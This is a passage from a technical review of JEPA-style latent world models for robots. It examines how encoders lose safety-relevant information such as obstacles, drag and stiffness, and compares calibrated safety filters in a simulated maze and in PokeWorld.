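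A poor local model is still a problem for a safety filter that learns its safety value from simulated trajectories.

Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, must constantly correct its gait. It covered 14.43 m on average at 3.61 m/s when planning used the true simulator, and 9.15 m at 2.91 m/s when planning used the model with the endpoint loss. With the two SIGReg models, it covered 0.06 m and 0.66 m. Dividing distance by speed gives about 4.0 seconds of walking with the true simulator and 3.1 with the endpoint model, which suggests that some of the endpoint model's runs ended early.

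PointMaze, where a point robot moves to a goal in a U-shaped maze, has no unstable modes, and the choice of loss made little difference there. With one-step prediction and the endpoint loss, the sampling planner succeeded in 100% of trials and the LQR in 80%. With multi-step prediction and SIGReg, they succeeded in 90% and 60%. Each rate is based on ten trials, so the differences are only one or two runs, and all the models came from a single random seed.

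The endpoint loss was not enough for every frozen encoder. A small trainable layer on top of iBOT, a pre-trained image encoder, reached 100% success with the LQR when trained with this loss and multi-step prediction. No version built on DINOv2 gave a working LQR. Toso and colleagues attribute this to scale. Near the upright position, DINOv2's latent moved 22 to 26 times as far as the physical state, while iBOT's moved about as far as the state. When they removed the direct state measurements from the iBOT models, success fell to zero with every controller. Those models could not get reliable velocities from images alone.

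### Balance and safety

Stabilization and safety are different requirements. In the two-coordinate example, suppose a state is safe while u lies between −1 and 1, and the system starts from either u = 0.01 or u = −0.01 with the same s. The latents are identical, so any controller that uses only the latent acts the same way in both runs. By step 21, the gap between the runs has grown from 0.02 to 2.17. That is wider than the safe range, so at least one run has left it. For this predicate, losing the unstable mode rules out a reliable filter as well as a reliable controller, because even a perfect backup policy would need the sign of u to push in the right direction.

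A latent that passes the eigenvector test may still lack information that safety depends on. For example, if a motor cools by itself, a latent may drop its temperature without affecting stability, but the latent then does not determine whether the motor is too hot to touch right now. Detectability ensures that the missing part fades eventually, but a proof of safety also needs a bound on the harm it can do before then, which a later section discusses.

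### Physical targets and other repairs

Other researchers have tried to fix the same weakness by training JEPA latents to predict more. The results depend a lot on which quantity is probed.

In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed the released LeWorldModel encoders on four tasks. Linear probes recovered position with an R² of about 0.95 but did no better than chance on velocity, even with three successive latents. The encoder processes one frame at a time, so no single latent can contain velocity. Three latents should in principle reveal motion, but the errors in the encoded positions can easily be larger than a small movement between frames. Their fix splits the latent into a pose code and a motion code, and a small network computes the motion code from differences between successive pose codes. In a task that required stopping at a goal, this cut the final distance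 from the goal by 55% on a pendulum and 64% on CartPole, compared with a model that had the same memory. The corresponding planning test on images from Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, showed no gain.

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, add two physical targets, which require each latent to predict the robot's own joint angles, gripper state and gripper pose, and each pair of latents to predict the change in joint angles. Without these targets, probes could barely read the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis in a cube-moving task, with a correlation of at most 0.11. A one-step inverse dynamics loss did not help. With the physical targets, the correlation was 0.94 for a linear probe and 0.98 for a nonlinear one. On a real two-armed robot, average success over three tasks rose from 60.0% to 79.3%.

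An inverse dynamics loss can train the action decoder to predict actions well while leaving an important part of the robot's own pose unreadable from the latent.

*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2026) measured how often a latent places a physically distant state at least as close as a physically near one. LeWorldModel did so in 45.5% of comparisons on the cube task, close to the 50% expected from random ordering. Adding five losses, one of which predicts robot and object positions, lowered this rate to 32.8% and raised planning success from 69.7% to 81.7%. Position prediction alone achieved nearly the same success on the cube task, but it lowered success from 82.3% to 67.2% on Reacher, a two-joint arm.

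Another physical target, in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), improved most probe results but made ball positions harder to read from the latent in environments with one and three balls. Organizing the latent around some quantities can displace information about others.

Two more repairs add no physical measurements. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) decodes the action from the difference between two latents instead of from the pair, so the decoder cannot rely on cues in either latent alone. Planning success on the cube task rose from 64.1% to 79.3%. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) predicts several future latents directly from the current one and the planned actions. On Push-T, the linear probe's correlation with the block's angle fell from 0.90 to 0.83 while the nonlinear probe's rose from 0.990 to 0.995, so an engineer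 using only linear probes would conclude that the latent had got worse.

### Things the robot cannot move

Theorem 1 applies only to directions that actions can reach. It does not cover the position q of an obstacle bolted to the floor, which actions cannot change in any number of steps. If the state includes q, then q′ = q whatever the robot does, which gives λ = 1. An encoder that drops q fails the eigenvector test, but Lemma 1 does not apply, because it assumes that some controller could bring every non-decaying mode to rest. The endpoint loss can be zero when the latent omits q, and so can the prediction loss if the obstacle does not affect the motion in the data.

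*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) gives an example of a latent that drops a moving object. The model's only guard against collapse is a one-step inverse dynamics loss. In a test world with one dot that the agent moves and another that wanders at random, the latent varied only with the two coordinates of the controlled dot and left out the other dot. The prediction loss also pushed the wandering dot out of the latent, because its motion is hard to predict. It would not push out a stationary obstacle in this way, and a latent might keep one by chance.

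Objects that the robot moves only by contact are an intermediate case. On Push-T, a linear probe recovered the block's orientation with an R² of 0.66 from the model of Ivashkov and colleagues and 0.93 from a model trained with SIGReg. The probe recovered the agent's position slightly better from the model of Ivashkov and colleagues, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.95. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their loss may discard information that later tasks need if it is irrelevant to the training actions, and they regard this as an advantage.

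Byrd and colleagues build the same preference into the architecture by splitting the latent, and they train the uncontrollable part to contain no information about the actions. Their model assumes that the controllable part of the world evolves separately from the rest, which is reasonable for colored rectangles in the background. An obstacle that stops the robot, such as a block in a maze corridor, violates this assumption, because where the robot can go then depends on the part of the latent that the planner ignores.

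## A block missing from a maze robot's latent

The robot's actions cannot move an obstacle bolted to the floor, so the endpoint inverse dynamics loss allows an encoder to leave it out of the latent. To test whether a trained encoder does this, Mootz and colleagues took the maze task and world model of Toso and colleagues, put a block at a random place in the maze, and retrained the model on images that show the block. The latent that the planner uses did not retain the block. They then compared three ways of building a safety filter for this robot and measured how many safe actions each one rejects.

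### The maze and the brake

The maze is a U-shaped path of seven cells on a five-by-five map. In each episode, a block fills one of the cells, and a planner pushes a ball through the rest of the maze toward a goal. The encoder receives the current and previous camera images along with the ball's exact position and velocity, which stand in for a real robot's motion sensors. The block appears only in the images. It fills a whole cell, so it is larger than the tiny objects that reconstruction tends to drop.

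The filter checks one action at a time, and each action is five pushes in a row. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. Mootz and colleagues call an action a hazard if its five pushes, or the braking that would follow, bring the ball into contact with a wall or the block. An action that leaves the ball clear of the wall but moving too fast to stop in time is therefore a hazard. In the recorded data, 16.8% of actions were hazards.

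With this definition, refusing is always safe if the ball starts from a recoverable state, meaning one from which it can brake to a standstill without touching anything. One step of braking leaves the ball in a recoverable state, because it is further along the same braking path. The ball can therefore reach an unrecoverable state only if the filter accepts a hazard. In all 2,500 simulated braking runs that Mootz and colleagues checked, the ball stopped and had no later contact.

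Braking, the backup policy in the maze, needs only the ball's velocity, so it works whether or not the latent contains the block. A missing block can therefore make only the check fail. In the Skittles filter, the backup policy used the same latent as the check, so a hazard missing from the latent could have made both fail.

Mootz and colleagues generated 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each. They trained on 1,600, used 400 to choose settings, and kept 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. They generated the calibration and test episodes only after fixing all models and settings.

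### Where the safety labels enter training

The simplest design trains the world model without safety labels, freezes it, and trains a classifier on its latent. Kim and colleagues did this to detect overheated wax. *AnySafe* adds a projector, a small network that rearranges the latent so that similar failures lie close together. A projector can make information easier to use, but its only input is the latent, so it cannot restore a block that the encoder left out.

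Joint training includes the labels in the world model's training. Mootz and colleagues added a network that predicts from the latent and the action whether the action is a hazard, and included its error in the world model's loss. This pushes the encoder to keep the block, and the planner and the filter share the resulting latent. Seo and colleagues also train a world model on data with failure labels, and *SafeDreamer* (2023) records a cost next to the reward at every step and trains on both.

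The third option leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. The planner proposes an action from its own latent, and the filter checks that action using the separate encoder's output. The encoder that Tabbara and colleagues trained on safety alone is an example. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) proposes a related representation, a probability distribution over how far the agent is from an unsafe state.

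A separate encoder leaves the world model unchanged, so it doesn't disturb the planner. However, the encoder has no transition model of its own, so the filter can't simulate several steps ahead in the new latent. This matters little in the maze, because each action's label already accounts for the braking that follows. Producing those labels requires a simulator that can run the brake after every recorded action, or a real robot that does the braking.

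### Overlap

Mootz and colleagues wanted to compare the latents from these three designs before training any filter on them. Recorded transitions almost never share an exact latent, so the researchers divided each latent space into 100 groups of nearby points and sorted the actions into nine bins by the direction and size of the total push. A cell is one group combined with one bin.

The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. In this made-up example, two latents each sort the same 80 safe transitions and 20 hazards into four cells. Latent A contains only the ball's position and velocity, while latent B also contains the block's position.

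| Cell | A: safe | A: hazards | B: safe | B: hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

With latent A, cells 2, 3 and 4 contain hazards, so the overlap is (24 + 18 + 8) / 80 = 0.625. With latent B, only cells 3 and 4 contain hazards, so the overlap is (4 + 8) / 80 = 0.15.

If a filter makes one decision per cell, the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse while refusing every hazard in the data. To see why, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards.

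- To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1.
- Refusing a cell also refuses the aⱼ safe transitions in it, so the filter refuses at least the sum of aⱼ over these cells.
- Dividing by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap.
- A filter that refuses exactly these cells refuses no more than this, so the minimum is achievable.

The minimum can drop sharply if the filter is allowed to miss a few hazards. With latent A, a filter that accepts cell 2 misses two of the 20 hazards, but it refuses 32.5% of the safe transitions instead of 62.5%.

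The overlap also depends on how fine the cells are. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be 0 for any latent, and with a single cell for everything it would be 1. Latents are therefore comparable only at the same resolution. The fiber defect, which Mootz and colleagues introduced in an earlier paper, would not help to rank the latents here, because with a yes-or-no safety label it equals 1 if any fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state.

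### Conformal calibration

To compare the filters themselves, Mootz and colleagues gave them all the same target for missed hazards. They trained the same small classifier on each latent. It gives every proposed action a score, higher for more dangerous actions, and the filter refuses an action if its score is at or above a threshold τ. Conformal calibration chooses τ from hazards that neither the encoder nor the classifier has trained on:

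1. Compute the scores of n held-out hazards and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the acceptable miss rate δ and let k be δ(n + 1), rounded down.
3. Set τ to the k-th lowest score.

In the maze, n was 598 and δ was 0.02, so δ(n + 1) = 11.98 and τ was the 11th lowest score. The filter misses a new hazard only if its score is below τ, and so among the 11 lowest of all 599 scores. If the new hazard comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 599, so the chance of a miss is at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

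This argument holds for any latent and any classifier. Even a classifier that returned random numbers between 0 and 1 would meet the limit. Its threshold would be about 0.018, and the filter would refuse about 98% of both safe actions and hazards. With a classifier that perfectly separated safe actions from hazards, the filter would refuse no safe actions. Because calibration fixes the miss rate for every latent, missing information mainly causes the filter to refuse safe actions.

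The guarantee requires the calibration hazards and the new hazard to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. Actions from the same episode are not exchangeable with actions from other episodes, since they share a block position and follow from one another. Mootz and colleagues therefore took one hazard from each calibration episode. Seo and colleagues handle this by first reducing each trajectory to a single number, a high quantile of its uncertainty scores.

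The guarantee also depends on which number the engineer calibrates. *AnySafe* calibrates the similarity between a latent and an image of the failure, but then applies the threshold to a learned safety value, so the guarantee holds for the filter only if the errors in that value are small. In the maze, Mootz and colleagues calibrate the same score that the filter uses.

### What the filters refused

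The table shows the results on recorded data, with all three filters calibrated to miss 2% of hazards. The last two rows concern the block. A block hazard is an action that would have been safe without the block.

| | Classifier on planner's latent | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
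| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The three filters missed about the same share of hazards, as expected from the calibration, but the separate encoder's filter refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Its overlap was less than half of theirs. The gap in overlap remained when Mootz and colleagues changed the number of latent groups. With 50 groups, the overlap was 0.97 to 1.00 for the planner's latent, 1.00 for joint training and 0.52 to 0.54 for the separate encoder. With 200 groups, it was 0.84 to 0.86 for the planner's latent, 0.78 to 0.81 for joint training and 0.37 for the separate encoder.

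A filter can accept most safe actions even when the overlap is near 1, as the filter on the planner's latent did when it refused only 30% of them at an overlap of 0.96. This is possible because the data contain roughly 18 hazards per cell on average, so a few stray hazards can put most safe transitions in a mixed cell. The trained classifier can also treat transitions in the same cell differently, and calibration lets it miss 2% of hazards. Overlap is more useful for ranking latents than for predicting refusals, and only when the differences are large. Joint training gave a slightly lower overlap than the planner's latent, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

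The calibration limit applies to hazards as a whole, so a filter can meet it while missing many hazards of a rare kind if it catches nearly all of the common ones. The filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of block hazards, more than seven times the target, but stayed within the limit because most hazards involve walls. It accepted 1.8% of all hazards, which suggests that block hazards are at most about 12% of the total (0.018/0.153).

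Engineers who know about the rare block hazards can calibrate on them separately. The guarantee would then cover those hazards too, but a filter without information about the block would have to refuse almost every action that a block might make dangerous.

### Scene pairs

To test directly whether each latent contains information about the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and action and differ only in the block's position, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

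The filter on the planner's latent separated none of the pairs. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The separate encoder's filter separated 86%. The pairs are deliberately hard cases, so error rates on them do not show how often the filters would fail in ordinary use.

The distances between latents follow the same pattern. For the planner's latent, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was 0.000012 times the typical distance between scenes from different pairs. The ratio was 0.011 for joint training and 0.88 for the separate encoder. The two scenes do not strictly share a fiber in the planner's latent, since their latents differ very slightly. But the classifier's scores for them differed by at most 0.00016, so the difference was useless to the filter. Here, information that may be present in Shannon's sense is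 out of reach for a realistic classifier.

### Why the planner's latent lost the block

Mootz and colleagues trained the planner's latent with next-latent prediction and the endpoint inverse dynamics loss, but that loss did not preserve information about the block. The theorem of Toso and colleagues covers only what the actions can change, so this result doesn't contradict it. Their original maze had no block, and they counted a run as a success if the ball ended near the goal.

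The encoder gains little from using the images because it receives the ball's position and velocity directly, and the change in velocity already shows how the ball was pushed. The images help with prediction only when the ball hits the block. If block hazards are at most 12% of hazards, and hazards are 16.8% of actions, then the block affects at most about 2% of actions.

Unlike the block, the walls never move, so a latent that contains the ball's position also determines how far the ball is from each wall. It can't determine the distance to a block that moves from episode to episode. In a task with two rooms, Ivashkov and colleagues found that the wall appeared in the latent as an empty band, since the agent could never be there.

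Ivashkov and colleagues also trained models on images of a triangle and varied which of its movements the agent controlled. When the triangle turned at random, outside the agent's control, a decoder trained on the latent drew a blurred average of all orientations. When the agent controlled the rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle.

Two changes might have kept the block in the latent without any safety labels, though Mootz and colleagues tested neither. The first is to train on recordings of a driver who steers around the block, because those actions depend on where the block is and random pushes don't. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that if the recorded actions depend on a feature the agent can't control, the encoder may keep that feature, which would help in this case.

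The second change is to add SIGReg. The block stays still during an episode and changes between episodes, so, like the steady lamp, it would supply variation that is easy to predict. Toso and colleagues replaced SIGReg with the endpoint loss in most of their models, and Mootz and colleagues followed that approach in their maze model.

### Driving through the maze

Mootz and colleagues also let the planner drive the ball with each filter in place. They ran 150 episodes per filter, with the same random starts, goals and block positions for each. An episode ended when the ball reached the goal or touched anything, or after 60 actions. In 109 episodes the start and goal were on the same side of the block, so the ball could reach the goal. The table gives goals reached and episodes stopped by the filter as shares of those 109, and contacts as shares of all 150. One row shows a reference filter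 that received the true state, including the block's position.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True state | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Classifier on planner's latent | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Joint training | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Separate encoder | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The other two filters stopped the ball before the goal in most episodes. The planner doesn't avoid walls or the block by itself, since its only objective is to bring the predicted latent close to the latent of the goal image.

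With the filter on the planner's latent, there were very few contacts in the 109 episodes with a reachable goal. Nearly all of them happened in the other 41, when the planner was trying to push the ball through the block, and most were with the block. The filter was too cautious where the path was clear and not cautious enough where the block was in the way.

The separate encoder's filter had about nine wall contacts, compared with one or two for the classifier on the planner's latent and none for joint training. Counting all contacts, it was the least safe of the three learned filters. This may be partly because a ball that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything. The true-state filter reached slightly more goals with half as many wall contacts, so caution does not have to reduce the number of goals that much. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until all filters had the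 same number of contacts and then count the goals.

The 2% limit does not settle this, because it applies only to hazards like those in the calibration data. The recorded actions were five separate random pushes, which partly cancel one another. The planner holds a single push for all five steps, so its actions are often more forceful. Even if the limit held, it would apply to each hazardous proposal separately. If the planner proposed ten hazards in an episode and the filter missed each independently with a probability of 2%, it would have an 18% chance of accepting at least one. Mootz and colleagues list the extension to planned actions as future work.

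### How much the comparison shows

The evidence is strong that the planner's latent lost information about the block, because the paired scenes differ only in the block, but it is weaker that this loss explains the difference in refusals. Mootz and colleagues also trained the same small classifier on the ball's position and velocity alone, and on the true state. The table shows the share of safe actions each filter refused at three target miss rates.

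| Classifier input | 0.2% missed | 2% missed | 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | 0.840 | 0.556 | 0.082 |
| True state | 0.600 | 0.259 | 0.050 |
| Planner's latent | 0.668 | 0.302 | 0.041 |
| Joint training | 0.643 | 0.318 | 0.042 |
| Separate encoder | 0.280 | 0.161 | 0.044 |

The classifier that received the true state refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% target, even though the true state determines every label. The classifier on the planner's latent, which lacks the block, refused 30.2%, and the one on the separate encoder's latent refused 16.1%. The classifier on position and velocity refused 55.6%, although the planner's latent seems to contain little more than those two quantities. Refusals on recorded data must therefore depend heavily on how easily a small classifier can use its input. The separate encoder has an advantage here because its training has already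 arranged its latent around the labels.

The labels may have made this worse. All the encoders and classifiers were trained on an earlier version of the labels that did not count contacts during the five pushes, while calibration and tests used the corrected version. A classifier that never learned to recognize some hazards gives them low scores, which lowers the threshold and increases refusals.

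The driving test is better evidence that the block matters. The true-state filter and the filter on the planner's latent used the same type of classifier and refused similar shares of safe recorded actions, yet the robot reached 74% of the goals with the true-state filter and 39% with the latent filter. At a target of 20%, the block makes no difference to refusals, probably because a filter can miss every block hazard and still meet the target.

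It is also unclear whether the separate encoder did better because it trained on labels alone, because it also differed in other ways. It was a convolutional network with a latent of 20 numbers, and it also learned to predict how long braking takes. The planner's latent and the jointly trained latent came from a vision transformer and had 192 numbers each. Training the convolutional network with the world model's losses, or the transformer on safety labels alone, would show how much the architecture matters.

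The comparison between the planner's latent and joint training is cleaner because both use the same architecture. Adding labels moved the two scenes of a pair about 900 times farther apart relative to other scenes, but they were still very close. The label loss had a weight of one, and a larger weight might have separated them more. Because the block matters in few actions, the label loss only weakly trains the encoder to represent it, and in joint training the other losses compete with the label loss.

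Mootz and colleagues trained the planner's latent and the jointly trained latent only once each, and the separate encoder three times. Results can vary a lot between training runs, as they did for one of Pendharkar's losses. The variation between calibration draws is known and smaller. Over 200 draws, the middle 80% of refusal rates ranged from 0.26 to 0.34 for the planner's latent, 0.28 to 0.36 for joint training, and 0.14 to 0.18 for the separate encoder.

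In the driving test, the separate encoder's filter also used a different classifier, the one trained together with its encoder. That classifier did slightly worse on recorded data, refusing 19.4% of safe actions and separating 79% of the scene pairs, so using it probably did not inflate the result.

These findings come from one maze and one world model. Tabbara and colleagues had more mixed results in other environments. Their encoder trained on safety alone led to fewer failures than the world model's frozen encoder in two of three tasks. But with the safety-only encoder's filter, the humanoid placed the apple in the bowl in 2% of episodes, compared with 18% for the frozen encoder and 36% without a filter. The filters were not calibrated to the same miss rate, and the two encoders again had different architectures. With the fine-tuned DINOv2 summary encoder, which had the fewest failures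 on this task, the humanoid still completed it in 44% of episodes.

An encoder trained only on contact labels would also have trouble with a constraint added later, such as one involving the varnished floor in the corridor. It compresses the whole image into 16 numbers, and its training does not reward recording anything that does not affect contact.

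## Mass, drag and stiffness, which no single frame shows

The planner's latent lost the block in the maze even though the block was visible in every image. No single image shows an object's mass. A robot learns it by pushing the object and watching what happens, so the latent has to retain evidence from earlier moments. The fiber condition also applies to these histories of actions and observations. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) calls a summary of the history a sufficient statistic for a function if it meets a condition of this kind.

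### A finger and identical objects

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a two-dimensional simulation, PokeWorld, in which a robot finger pushes one object around. All the objects look the same, but the simulator draws a new mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k for each episode. The object's velocity v follows

m · dv/dt = k d^(3/2) n − γ m v + (force from the walls)

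where d is how far the finger presses into the object and n is the direction of contact. Once the finger lets go, the first term disappears and the mass cancels, so the speed falls as e^(−γt) and a free glide reveals the drag. Mass determines how much speed a push adds. Stiffness determines how high and how brief the force peak is at contact, and it hardly changes the motion afterwards.

The simulated robot has a small grayscale camera, proprioception of its finger's position and velocity, and a touch sensor that records the peak force within each step. Before training any world model, Tan and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the true mass (m), drag (γ) and stiffness (k) from 16 steps of these raw readings. They scored it by R², on which always guessing the average gets 0, and call the result a recovery reference. With all the sensors, on stretches that included contact,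 it was 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness.

On pure glides, the same kind of network recovered drag at 0.99 from the images alone. The 0.41 is therefore low mainly because it is hard to infer an object's drag from images while a finger is touching it. Without the reference, an engineer who saw a weak drag probe on the contact stretches would probably blame the encoder.

### Touch as an input and touch as a target

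Tan and colleagues then trained JEPA world models that differed only in which sensors they received and which they predicted. Every model predicted its own future latents and used SIGReg to prevent collapse. Some also predicted the raw touch or proprioception readings. The table gives the R² of linear probes on stretches with contact, averaged over three training runs.

| Inputs | Predicted besides the latent | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
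|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, proprioception, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, proprioception, touch | Proprioception, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Recovery reference, all sensors | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Although the second model received the full touch signal at every step, the probe predicted stiffness from it only at chance. The probe reached 0.43 on the third model, which never received touch but had to predict it.

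A model trained with squared error does best by predicting the average outcome given its inputs, so encoding a quantity lowers the loss only if that quantity shifts the average. Stiffness barely shifts the object's motion. It does shift the touch reading, but when the only target is the next latent, the encoder can remove touch from the target by leaving it out of the latent. Pendharkar's unpredictable bit could disappear in the same way. The encoder can't alter a target made of raw touch readings. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness readout fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

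The 0.43 is higher than the recovery reference for stiffness from images and actions, which was −0.03. This is probably because the recurrent network used for the reference received only the object's track, extracted from the images, while the world model saw whole images, including the finger pressing into the object. The reference measures how well one estimator did with one summary of the data, and Tan and colleagues do not call it an upper bound.

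Nonlinear probes also found no stiffness in the second model, but this adds little, because they scored 0.00 on mass where the linear probe had scored 0.21, so they evidently fitted poorly. One run trained the model on the true parameters, which are available only in a simulator, and the readout rose to 0.92 for stiffness and 0.73 for mass. This is stronger evidence that the latent had room for both.

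### Sixteen steps ahead

How far ahead a model has to predict also affects what it keeps. An object that starts at speed v and glides under drag γ travels v(1 − e^(−γt))/γ in time t. PokeWorld's steps last 0.05 seconds and its drag ranges from 0.5 to 4. After one step, the object with the least drag is only 0.004v ahead of the one with the most, so drag has little effect on a one-step loss. After 16 steps the gap is 0.42v, about 100 times larger.

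In experiments with a low SIGReg weight, models that saw only images and predicted one step ahead had a velocity readout of 0.30 and a position readout of 0.85. Predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.64 and 0.99. With five times the SIGReg weight, the same change raised the position readout from 0.05 to 0.90. Three separate one-step predictions with the same total loss weight helped much less (0.39 for velocity at the low SIGReg weight), so most of the gain came from predicting further ahead. Gao and Xu similarly credit multi-step training for what their nonlinear probes recovered, and it may be an easy way to improve the weak velocity readouts of models such as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2.

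Drag remained hard to read out during contact even with a long prediction horizon. All the models in the table predicted 16 steps ahead, and their drag readouts stayed at 0.14 or below, because the next push determines most of what follows.

### Readable and used

A probe shows what can be extracted from the latent, but a safety filter that simulates trajectories relies on the model's predictions. Those predictions may depend on a quantity the probe missed or be unaffected by one it found. To measure this dependence, Tan and colleagues fit one line to the forecast as a parameter varies and another to the true outcome, then divide the first slope by the second. A ratio of 1 means the forecast changes at the same rate as the true outcome, and 0 means it does not change with the parameter.

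The model in the fourth row of the table had a ratio of 1.04 for drag on free glides. Its forecasts were somewhat too short overall, but they shortened with drag at about the right rate. However, its drag readout was well below the recovery reference, even on glides.

The converse failure, in which a probe can read a parameter but the model predicts its effect wrongly, is more worrying. Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets that made each parameter easy to read, such as the change in the logarithm of the speed, which is proportional to drag. A probe then read drag almost perfectly on glides, yet the distance the model predicted grew with drag when it should have shrunk.

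Mass was readable, but the predictions underused it. The extra targets raised the readout of mass at the start of a push from 0.10 to 0.48. The predicted effect of the push then varied with mass at 0.23 of the true rate, up from 0.05, but the error in the predicted effect did not fall.

Part of the problem was the network that turns the latent into a forecast. Tan and colleagues froze the model with the extra targets and trained new forecasting networks on the same recorded pushes. On their error scale, 0 is an exact forecast and 1 is the error from predicting that the push does nothing. A network trained to match future latents had an error of 0.34, and giving it the true parameters lowered the error only to 0.33. A network trained to predict how far the push moved the object had an error of 0.19.

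The same training on the model without the extra targets also gave an average error of 0.19. But that model's predicted effect varied with mass at only 0.06 of the true rate, compared with 0.60 for the model with the extra targets. Two forecasts with the same average error can therefore differ tenfold in how much they vary with mass, and an engineer who checks only the average error will miss the difference.

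Wen, Li and colleagues (2026, *JEPA-x*) found a similar gap with positions. Training a latent to output object poses raised the position readout from 0.978 to 0.991, but success on a set of tabletop tasks stayed at about 54%. Their method uses the simulator's state during training as a second view of the same trajectory, and predicts each view's future from the other. It left the position readout at 0.978 but raised success to 78.2%. The predictions of a new predictor trained on their frozen latent drifted less than a third as much as those of one trained on the frozen latent from ordinary training.

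### Force on a real robot

RH20T is a dataset of camera and force-sensor recordings from real robot arms. Tan and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on one arm's recordings and tested them on 12 held-out tasks. The table gives the R² for force at the current moment and 0.4 seconds later.

| Model | Force now | Force 0.4 s later |
|---|---|---|
| Images in, force as a target | −0.21 | −0.09 |
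| Images, pose and force in, no force target | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Images, pose and force in, pose and force as targets | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Same network, untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |

An untrained network with random weights preserved the force signal almost intact. Training it only to predict future latents removed that signal, though the trained latent still encoded the arm's position (0.96). When the training targets included force, the latent kept the current force, and prediction of future force improved to the level of a recurrent network trained directly on the raw readings (0.46).

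Using force only as a target did not help here, although it did in PokeWorld. A coarse grayscale view of a robot arm shows little about how hard the gripper is pressing, so the information was probably never in the images. RH20T has no labels for mass or friction, so this test covers force, which the robot measures directly, rather than a quantity it has to infer.

### Will it slide off the table?

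Suppose PokeWorld had an open edge, and the finger releases an object 0.3 units from the edge, moving toward it at 0.5 units per second. The object glides 0.5/γ units in total, where γ is its drag, so it falls if γ is below 1.67. Drag is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 4, so one in three such objects falls, although they all have the same position and speed at release. A latent that omits drag leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about whether the object falls. A filter that uses this latent must refuse every such release to prevent the falls, although two thirds of the releases are harmless.

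Before a push, the predicate depends on mass and drag only through their product mγ, because a short push with impulse J gives the object a speed of J/m and it then glides J/(mγ). An object with m = 3 and γ = 0.5 and another with m = 0.5 and γ = 3 can share a latent without affecting the prediction, since both products are 1.5. Once both are moving at 0.5 units per second, the first will glide 1 unit and the second 0.17, so the shared latent no longer determines which one falls. Stiffness affects neither prediction, though it would matter if the predicate were "the push cracks the object".

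None of this helps if the history doesn't contain the evidence. A robot that has pushed an object without ever letting go has little information about its drag, and no encoder can recover what was never observed. The robot could assume the lowest drag it might meet, which in this example means never releasing an object faster than 0.15 units per second. Or it could first nudge the object while it is far from the edge and watch how it moves.

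Mehta and Baviskar (2026), in *CALIPER*, tested how much such trial pushes improve prediction. In two clips, a puck struck a simulated box of unknown mass and friction in full view. A third clip stopped at the moment of contact, and a linear readout on a frozen encoder predicted the slide. Strike speed alone gave an R² of 0.52. Adding the first two clips raised this to 0.995 for V-JEPA 2, and replacing them with clips of another box lowered it to 0.50, so the readout was using that box's own history.

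An untrained network did nearly as well, at 0.977, because with a fixed camera the distance a box slides is just a shift in pixels. When Mehta and Baviskar varied the camera, lighting and clutter from clip to clip, V-JEPA 2 kept 0.974 and the untrained network fell to 0.476. When the readout was used to choose a push speed for a target distance, the typical error was 4.0 mm with V-JEPA 2 and 19.6 mm with the untrained network. So a high score in a clean laboratory scene is poor evidence that an encoder would support a check on a real table.

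A latent that passes such a test can still lead to a bad forecast. If a filter simulated the glide with Tan and colleagues' model, it would wrongly predict that a slippery object stops sooner than a sticky one, and would tend to approve the releases that end with the object on the floor. A classifier trained on the latent might get the same cases right. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) uses recent transitions to account for changes in payload or friction, and separately checks an explicit safety condition under several candidate models of the dynamics.

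### When the camera looks away

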